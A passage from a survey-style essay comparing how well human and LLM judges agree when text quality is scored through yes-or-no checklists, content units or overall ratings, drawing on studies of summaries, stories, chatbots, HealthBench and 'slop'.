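The results for each type of error are more informative:

| Error marked by crowd workers | Alpha |
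|---|---|
| A character appears without introduction | 0.69 |
| The scene changes abruptly | 0.30 |
| The text contradicts something else in the summary | 0.13 |
| The text refers to an event or object as if already mentioned | 0.10 |

Low agreement on contradictions fits the hypothesis, because a judge has to connect two places in the text. But the alphas for the first and last errors are far apart, even though both involve missing information. A worker can check whether a name has appeared before, but whether an event needs more background depends on the reader. In a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, only one worker objected that the text never explains why Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work.

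The second study, *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023), had seven trained crowd workers judge 500 short stories by GPT-3. In one version, workers read the story and scored its coherence from 0 to 100. In the other, they saw one sentence at a time, said whether it was coherent with what came before, chose reasons if it wasn't, and scored the whole story only at the end. Alpha for the whole-story score was 0.66 in the first version and 0.86 in the second.

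The 0.86 measures agreement on an overall rating, not on a sum of small judgments. Working through the sentences may have raised agreement by making everyone read carefully and consider the same problems. Workers agreed less on whether a sentence was irrelevant (0.76) than on whether it was badly connected (0.88) or inconsistent (0.86). Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that readers differ in how readily they imagine a link that would make a stray detail relevant.

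Relevance was also an exception in a study of chatbots. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), paid annotators judged 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. They answered yes-or-no questions about each chatbot message, such as whether it contradicted an earlier one. They also rated single messages and whole conversations from 1 to 5, and compared conversations in pairs. The annotators agreed more on most of the yes-or-no questions than on most of the other judgments.

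Annotators who rated single messages also judged small pieces of text, but they answered a broader question than the yes-or-no ones. They agreed less, which suggests that splitting up a text isn't enough if the judge still has to decide what a 3 means. However, annotators had to pass a training test for the yes-or-no questions, which may explain part of the difference. In an early pilot, agreement among graduate students rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after Finch and colleagues split the questions into smaller groups, although the conversations also changed.

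Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could distinguish, which measures sensitivity rather than agreement. The question about false facts separated all six pairs and the one about self-contradiction separated five, while whole-conversation ratings of informativeness and consistency separated two each. There was no such gain for relevance, where the questions about irrelevant messages and about ignoring the user separated two pairs each, the same as the whole-conversation rating. The full set of selected yes-or-no questions took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with three minutes for all the whole-conversation ratings.

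Self-contradiction doesn't fit the hypothesis well, since the evidence is in two messages. It may be easier to judge in a chat, where the two messages are often short and explicit, than in a long summary. A better rule may be that a quality splits well when the question specifies what to look for and what counts as finding it. Such a question is easier to write when the evidence is in a single sentence, but that isn't always necessary.

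### Factual consistency and repetition

Factual consistency should be among the easiest qualities to split, and the gain Krishna and colleagues found for faithfulness supports this. Crowd workers can show very low agreement when they judge whole summaries. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) used 100 articles from each of two news collections, with four machine summaries per article. Three workers judged each set of four, either by rating every summary from 1 to 5 or by picking the most and least consistent, a method called best-worst scaling.

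| | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, best and worst | Correlation between halves, ratings | Correlation between halves, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The correlations compare the systems' scores in two halves of the study. Most CNN/DailyMail summaries were rated 4 or 5, and Tang and colleagues think the forced choice made workers look for small differences. On XSum, where the summaries are one sentence long and errors are more common, ratings worked about as well as the forced choice.

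Steen and Markert found that forced rankings lowered agreement on repetition, probably because most of their summaries had no repetition. The two results are compatible if nearly all the CNN/DailyMail summaries differed slightly in accuracy while many of Steen and Markert's summaries were tied on repetition. Neither study measured this.

Individual workers weren't consistent either. When 43 of them repeated their judgments a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points. A ten-point scale raised alpha to 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.30 on XSum. Alpha rose to 0.29 and 0.31, respectively, when workers also scored the gap between the best and worst summaries and those scores were used in the ranking.

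Tang and colleagues didn't test small judgments, and their low alphas can't be compared directly with the much higher agreement on clauses found by Krishna and colleagues, who used carefully screened freelancers. Shah and colleagues provide a closer comparison because the same therapists judged faithfulness both overall and sentence by sentence. The therapists agreed far more when they checked each sentence.

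### Style

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors barely agreed on whether a text was "slop", the popular term for poor AI-generated writing. They gave each text a yes-or-no verdict, then highlighted and labelled problem passages. On the 55 texts that all three judged, kappa for the overall verdict was between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair of editors.

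The editors agreed more on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with another editor's, depending on the pair. But this measure doesn't correct for chance overlap, which happens often when editors highlight a lot of text.

Support for the hypothesis about local evidence depends on which agreement statistic is used. On AC1, agreement on the labels was 0.75 for factuality but only 0.24 for relevance, 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. However, the editors used the factuality label much less often, and AC1 tends to be high when most answers are "no". On ordinary kappa, factuality (0.18) was hardly different from relevance (0.17) or structure (0.13), and only tone (0.01) was clearly lower. Breaking style into named faults gave the editors a shared vocabulary, but even after three rounds of guided discussion, there is little sign that they applied the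 same labels to the same texts.

Some yes-or-no questions about a story are still large judgments, because answering them requires assessing the whole story. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) evaluated 48 short stories with 14 such questions, including whether the ending feels earned and whether the characters are complex enough. Ten creative-writing experts judged the stories. They agreed moderately on single questions and strongly on the totals, as we would expect from averaging.

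### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

Professionals can also disagree about narrow questions. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decided whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians, covering 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

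Since 77% of all decisions were yes, two physicians answering yes at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4. Another measure, which weights "no" decisions as heavily as the more common "yes" decisions, showed agreement of 0.57 to 0.73 on a scale up to 1, depending on the subject.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% combines disagreement over particular cases with real differences between answers that both physicians recognized, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model doesn't separate the two. They attribute all of it to disagreement, but the rate of split decisions implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variation. On either estimate, training physicians to be equally strict would leave most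 of the disagreement in place.

Physicians disagreed most often when the patient's message was unclear or left out important information. They split in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. They may differ over whether a chatbot should ask for more details or answer with what it has, and a yes-or-no criterion doesn't settle that. But no physician judged the same case twice, so some splits may be slips or changes of mind. HealthBench also has no overall ratings of the same answers, so it can't show whether the criteria reduced disagreement.

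### Agreement by quality

The measures and judges differ from row to row, so only figures within a row can be compared.

| Quality | Method with higher agreement | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of medical answers | Sentence ratings, but nearly all were positive | 0.90 against 0.74 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Relevance of medical answers | Whole-answer ratings | 0.71 against 0.32 | Bologna and colleagues |
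| Communication of risks | Unclear | 0.43 or 0.27 against 0.24 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Completeness of therapy notes | Checklist | 0.52 against 0.08 | Shah and colleagues |
| Faithfulness of therapy notes | Sentence checks | 0.62 against 0.18 | Shah and colleagues |
| Coherence of long summaries | Error marking, by trained workers | 0.69 against 0.19 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Coherence of short stories | Overall score after judging each sentence | 0.86 against 0.66 | Maimon and Tsarfaty |
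| Coherence of news summaries | Ranking over rating; no small judgments | 0.43 against 0.22 | Steen and Markert |
| Repetition in news summaries | Rating over ranking; no small judgments | 0.27 against 0.18 | Steen and Markert |
| Factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | Best and worst over rating; no small judgments | 0.16 against 0.04 | Tang and colleagues |
| Style ("slop") | Neither; both low | 0.01 to 0.18 for labels, −0.12 to 0.11 overall | Shaib and colleagues |

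## Do the two kinds of score measure the same thing?

Judges can agree with each other equally closely on overall ratings and on small judgments, even when the two scores favour different texts. The direct test is to score the same systems both ways and compare the results.

Liu and colleagues compared content-unit scores with three ratings from the same pool of workers, using 100 news articles. Workers gave the first-impression rating without seeing the article or the reference, the article-based rating after seeing the article, and the similarity rating by comparing the summary with the reference. The table shows how closely the average scores of 12 systems correlated. The content-unit scores include a penalty for summaries longer than the reference.

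| Correlation across 12 systems | Article-based rating | Similarity rating | Content units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-impression rating | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Article-based rating | | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Similarity rating | −0.25 | | 0.76 |
| Summary length | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

The article-based ratings had almost no correlation with the content-unit scores (−0.09), although both should show whether a summary contains the important information. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 12 systems (rough 95% interval −0.6 to 0.5). The article-based ratings were nearly interchangeable with workers' first impressions, so seeing the article hardly changed which systems workers preferred.

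However, whether workers compared a summary with the article or with the reference seems to have mattered more than whether they gave one score or many answers. The similarity rating is also a single score for a whole summary, but it correlated at 0.76 with content units and at −0.25 with the article-based rating.

### Length, taste and the reference summary

The length penalty explains part of the result. Without it, content-unit scores also rise with length. The 12 systems' average scores on 500 articles correlate at 0.76 with the average length of their summaries across the whole test set. If one score correlates with length at 0.875 and another at 0.762, the lowest correlation they can have with each other is

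0.875 × 0.762 − √((1 − 0.875²)(1 − 0.762²)) = 0.35

The relation with length may have been weaker on the 100 rated articles, but content-unit scores without the penalty would probably still have correlated positively with the article-based ratings.

The penalty lowers a summary's score for every word beyond the reference's length, and all 12 systems wrote more than the references, which averaged 55 words. Workers seem to have seen the extra words as a benefit. They may have been right, since a 75-word summary has room for more key points. The near-zero correlation partly reflects this disagreement about how long a summary should be.

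The two kinds of score agreed more closely at DUC, where responsiveness ratings correlated with Pyramid scores at 0.81 in 2005 and 0.60 in 2006. DUC limited summary length, used expert raters and had several references per topic.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 in a separate comparison with three other language models. Length can't explain GPT-3's result there, because the content-unit scores in this table have no length penalty.

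| Summaries by | First impression | Article-based rating | Similarity rating | Content units present | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 70 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 70 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 62 |
| Reference writers | 2.85 | 2.94 | | | 55 |

GPT-3 ranked first when workers ignored the reference and last when they used it. Its summaries were as long as BART's, so the workers who ignored the reference must have preferred them for some reason other than length.

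Liu and colleagues suspect that workers' general taste influenced their ratings. Workers already preferred GPT-3's summaries before they saw the article, and may have carried that preference over when asked about key points. Among four workers who had each judged about 20 examples, a worker's article-based ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the ratings the same worker gave before seeing the article, but only 0.19 with other workers' article-based ratings. Personal taste evidently had a strong influence on these workers, though four are too few to show how strong it is in general.

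Another explanation is that the references are poor, and summaries score higher on content units when they resemble the references. Workers rated the references lowest, with or without the article. Training on many references from this collection had taught BART and BRIO which facts such summaries usually include. GPT-3 had no such training, so it could have picked equally important facts and received no credit for them. Its rating lead over BART grew from 0.14 points on first impression to 0.24 when workers could see the article. If its summaries had only looked informative, we would expect seeing the article to reduce that lead.

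The reference summaries received low ratings, but they were also the shortest texts, so their length may explain the ratings. Ratings of summaries cut to equal length would be more informative.

Later language models did much better on content units. *QAPyramid* tested ten systems on 50 articles from the same collection. GPT-4's summaries contained 55% of the question-and-answer pairs, almost the same as BRIO's 56%. The newer models may be better at choosing facts, but the improvement could also come from the example summary they were given first or from the different units.

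### What the writer of the list decides

Before any judge reads a text, whoever writes the list decides which facts count, how finely to divide them, how to weight them and which errors to look for. High agreement among the judges doesn't show that these decisions were good.

A summary's score depends partly on how the protocol divides content into units. Under Liu and colleagues' protocol, "British firm developed the vaccine" is a single unit. A summary that says the vaccine took 30 years to develop, but not who developed it, gets no credit for that unit. *QAPyramid* uses separate question-answer pairs for who developed something and what they developed, so the same summary earns partial credit. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a given predicate, such as "developed".

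*QAPyramid* argues that without an exact definition of a unit, people write units that differ in content and size. But its own rule of writing questions for each predicate needed corrections. Software found no verb in "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg", so the researchers wrote questions for that sentence and others like it by hand. They also removed duplicate question-answer pairs, which affected about 10% of the data. Even then, a summary could earn credit for the same information more than once.

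The two sets of units gave clearly different scores to the same summaries. BART's summaries contained 51% of the question-and-answer pairs but only 37% of the atomic content units. Four other systems trained on this collection also scored 10 to 15 points higher with the pairs. Some of this difference comes from more lenient instructions to the judges.

The order of the five systems was nearly the same under both methods, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80, which means that one pair out of ten swapped places. For different summaries of the same article, tau was only 0.435. Judges agreed with each other about equally well under both methods, with alphas of 0.74 and 0.75, so two methods can have equally high agreement among judges and still differ considerably on which summary is best.

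In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who writes the units. They compared units written by people, units written by GPT-4, whole sentences from the reference, and random phrases of three to five words. A language model then checked which units each summary contained. The table shows how well the resulting scores correlated with Pyramid scores based on human judgments.

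| Units | Systems: CNN/DailyMail | Systems: XSum | Systems: TAC 2009 | Single summaries: CNN/DailyMail | Single summaries: XSum | Single summaries: TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

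Even random phrases worked nearly as well as carefully written units for comparing systems. Human-written units worked best for scoring single summaries, especially on XSum, where a reference averages 21 words and each sentence contains more than two facts. The comparison favours human-written units because human judges had used those same units to produce the Pyramid scores. Three of the researchers inspected a sample and found GPT-4's units about as clear and accurate as the human-written ones.

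All four kinds of unit came from the same references. The results suggest that a laboratory comparing systems needn't worry much about how finely it divides a reference, but they don't show whether the reference contains the right facts.

Weighting the questions seems to matter less, at least for one checklist. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used 20% of SummEval's expert ratings to estimate how much each yes-or-no question should count. For ten of the 12 LLM judges tested, the weighted scores matched the experts' ratings slightly less well than the simple share of yes answers did. The researchers estimated weights for 23 to 35 questions per quality from only about 320 summaries, so the weights may have been too noisy to help.

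Penalties can change a ranking much more. In *QAPyramid*, summaries by Llama 3 8B, a small language model, averaged 273 tokens, partly because the model sometimes repeated itself. The summaries contained 54% of the question-and-answer pairs, the fourth-highest share among ten systems. After penalties for length and repetition, the model came last with a score of 0.40. It is sensible to penalize endless repetition, but the size of that penalty was not based on any judge's answers.

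### Errors that nobody listed

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a text has a fault its checklist doesn't mention. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems with known security problems and had LLM judges grade reports about them. Some reports were correct, and others had a planted flaw, such as leaving out a problem or reporting one that didn't exist. A report passed only if it satisfied every check.

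Judges caught 52% of the flawed reports with two handwritten checks for each system, 74% with four, and all of them with six. The researchers then added a real security problem that the writer of the checks hadn't known about. Judges using the six checks caught none of the reports that left it out.

When asked for an overall verdict without any criteria, the main judge passed every report that missed one of the original problems. When given the narrow questions plus a broad one asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, it caught every omission of the added problem.

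A model used to review this checklist deleted the broad question as vague in nearly every case. The share of these omissions that the checklist caught then fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Advocates of small judgments try to avoid broad questions, but in this experiment one broad question caught omissions that the narrow questions missed.

### Agreement between language models

LLM judges now do much of this work, and checklists seem to increase agreement between them too. For *CheckEval*, Lee and colleagues wrote a few yes-or-no questions about each quality of a summary or chat reply and had GPT-4o add more. Twelve language models then answered the questions and also gave ordinary ratings, mostly from 1 to 5 for SummEval's summaries and from 1 to 3 for replies in Topical-Chat, a set of conversations.

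| Agreement between 12 judge models | SummEval: alpha | SummEval: kappa | Topical-Chat: alpha | Topical-Chat: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Ratings converted to high or low | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Checklist answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to high or low to check whether the checklist did better just because it had two options. They tried counting the middle rating both ways, as high and as low, which gives the ranges in the table.

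The alphas and kappas for these converted ratings are inconsistent. With two options and no missing answers, alpha and Fleiss's kappa should be nearly identical in a dataset this large, as they are for the checklist. At least one set must contain an error or come from different data. If the kappas are right, the checklist's advantage over high-or-low ratings is about 0.20 on SummEval and only 0.06 on Topical-Chat.

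The checklist figures also appear to pool answers to many different questions. As with content units, some of the agreement may therefore arise only because almost every text passes certain questions.

Checklists also raised the models' average correlation with SummEval's expert ratings from 0.40 to 0.48. When three people with research experience answered the checklists for 20 summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original ratings. This is fairly direct evidence that the two methods measure similar qualities. However, with only 20 summaries, the rough 95% interval is 0.36 to 0.87, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries of widely different quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

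Some of the remaining difference may come from how the experts rated the texts. SummEval's definition of fluency covers grammar, capitalization and formatting, and the checklist follows it closely. Lee and colleagues think the experts often judged general readability instead. If so, a checklist could follow the written definition more closely than the experts did and still have a lower correlation with their ratings.

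In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) raised agreement between LLM judges without bringing the judges' scores detectably closer to people's. They gave five models from three companies a scoring guide for SummEval. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, also split the guide into narrower criteria and rewrote those on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria. In every version, the judges still gave one score for each quality.

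| Scoring guide | Alpha between judges | Kendall's tau with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into narrower criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, with the most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, with other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Presenting the guide as a list of narrower criteria did not increase agreement, but rewriting the disputed criteria increased it by 0.069 over the original guide (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

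Han and Kim's explanation is that a model rewriting an unclear criterion without seeing human judgments has to choose one meaning for it. The judges then all apply that meaning, even if the experts understood the criterion differently.

Narrow questions can also lead two judges to make the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion requires that an answer ask no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave five judges an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions, and two wrongly agreed that it met the criterion. One of the two had correctly explained that the answer broke the rule, then recorded the opposite verdict.

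### Changing the criteria and changing the format

Asgari and colleagues separated the effect of the criteria from the effect of the format by giving judges the same criteria in three formats: a yes-or-no checklist, a paragraph to read as a whole, and separate checks to score from 1 to 5.

| Share of correct reports passed | Checklist | Paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six checks written by a person | 96% | 98% | 96% |
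| Twelve checks written by a model | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Judges caught every flawed report in all six conditions, so the conditions differed only in how judges treated correct reports. Most of the model's unfair checks covered things the task had never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Using the model's checklist, three judge models each passed between 0 and 4% of correct reports, so they agreed almost completely but were wrong about nearly all of those reports. All three were Claude models, and judges from other companies might have differed more.

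The pass rule made unfair checks especially harmful. If ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct reports, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. For another model-written checklist, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%. Most decomposed scores add up the answers, so a single unfair question usually matters less.

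Format mattered more on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people had marked invented content. Judges given ten general checks as a checklist passed 41% of the texts that people considered faithful, compared with 75% when the same checks appeared as a paragraph and 81% when there were no criteria. But judges using the checklist also caught 95% of the texts with invented content, compared with 88% without criteria.

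Asgari and colleagues attribute the gap between 41% and 75% to the pass rule. A judge reading a paragraph can overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful answer, but a judge using the checklist must reject it. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed one check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. The human annotators had accepted such conclusions, which are often needed to combine information from several passages.

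Broad scales also gave different results with different judges. When a report needed 5 out of 5 on a general scale to pass, the smallest Claude model passed 13% of correct reports, the middle one 56% and the largest 79%, so the result depended on how readily each model gave top marks.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, also found that yes-or-no questions made rankings depend less on the judge. They compared 16 language models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, using judges from three companies. For the overall score, a judge marked each answer from 1 to 10, using a checklist as guidance. For the decomposed score, the judge answered yes or no to each criterion. The researchers then removed criteria they considered uninformative, unstable or misleading.

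| Scoring method | Models given the same rank by the two least similar judges | Average rank correlation between judges | Average gap between neighbouring models (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 2.24 |
| Yes-or-no criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 2.22 |
| Yes-or-no criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 3.26 |

The improvement from 7 to 14 is good evidence for yes-or-no scoring, although the overall scores already gave very similar rankings (rank correlation 0.986). The increase from 14 to 16 is less convincing, because the filter used the same judges' answers about the same 16 models. One of its rules removed criteria that the two highest-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed, which deleted evidence against the existing ranking.

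Filtering also widened the average gap between models from 2.22 to 3.26 points, but this doesn't mean the scores became more informative. The researchers removed 35% of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed. If none of the removed criteria had distinguished between models, the smaller total alone would have widened the gap to 2.22/0.65, or about 3.4 points.

GPT-5.2 wrote all the criteria after seeing three example answers, including one of its own, and then came first in the final ranking. It may well have been the best of the 16 models, but three judges applying its criteria consistently would also have put it first if those criteria mainly described the way it writes. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare the ranking with human judgments, so we can't use the judges' agreement to tell these two explanations apart.

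### Standards from outside the scores

Agreement between judges sets an upper limit on validity. Random errors weaken a score's correlation with everything else, so in standard measurement theory a score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If we treat alpha as the reliability, one article-based rating in Liu and colleagues' study, with an alpha of 0.22, could correlate with true quality at no more than 0.47. For a content-unit score with an alpha of 0.76, the limit is 0.87. Averaging several article-based ratings would raise the 0.47 limit. But a score's actual correlation with true quality can be far below its limit, and we can't tell how far from the agreement between judges.

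To find out which score better reflects what readers need, researchers would have to compare both with an independent measure, such as how well people perform a task using the summary. People could read only the bridge summary, then plan a drive across town for June or say whether local shopkeepers would welcome the closure. If people with higher-scoring summaries did no better, the score would be a poor guide to usefulness for those tasks. The tasks should come from people who need the information, because questions based on a reference summary would reintroduce its writer's choices about what to include.

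A count of errors confirmed by experts would be a better standard for accuracy. Experts who had neither written the checklist nor given the ratings could check every claim against its source and discuss the doubtful cases. Their count could have shown which of Shah and colleagues' two conflicting faithfulness rankings was right.

Testing with planted flaws takes less work, because the researcher already knows the right answer. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and it must include enough correct texts. One model-written checklist in Asgari and colleagues' study led judges to reject nearly everything. That checklist would appear 89% accurate on a test set where 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% accurate, about the same as guessing, on a set where half were flawed.

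Human verdicts can also improve a list of checks. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 48 texts from RAGTruth with people's verdicts and had it revise the ten general checks. On other texts from the collection, the revised list passed 71% of faithful texts, up from 43%, and still caught 89% of unfaithful ones, down from 91%. When the model then reviewed the list again without human verdicts, the share of faithful texts passed fell to 46%.
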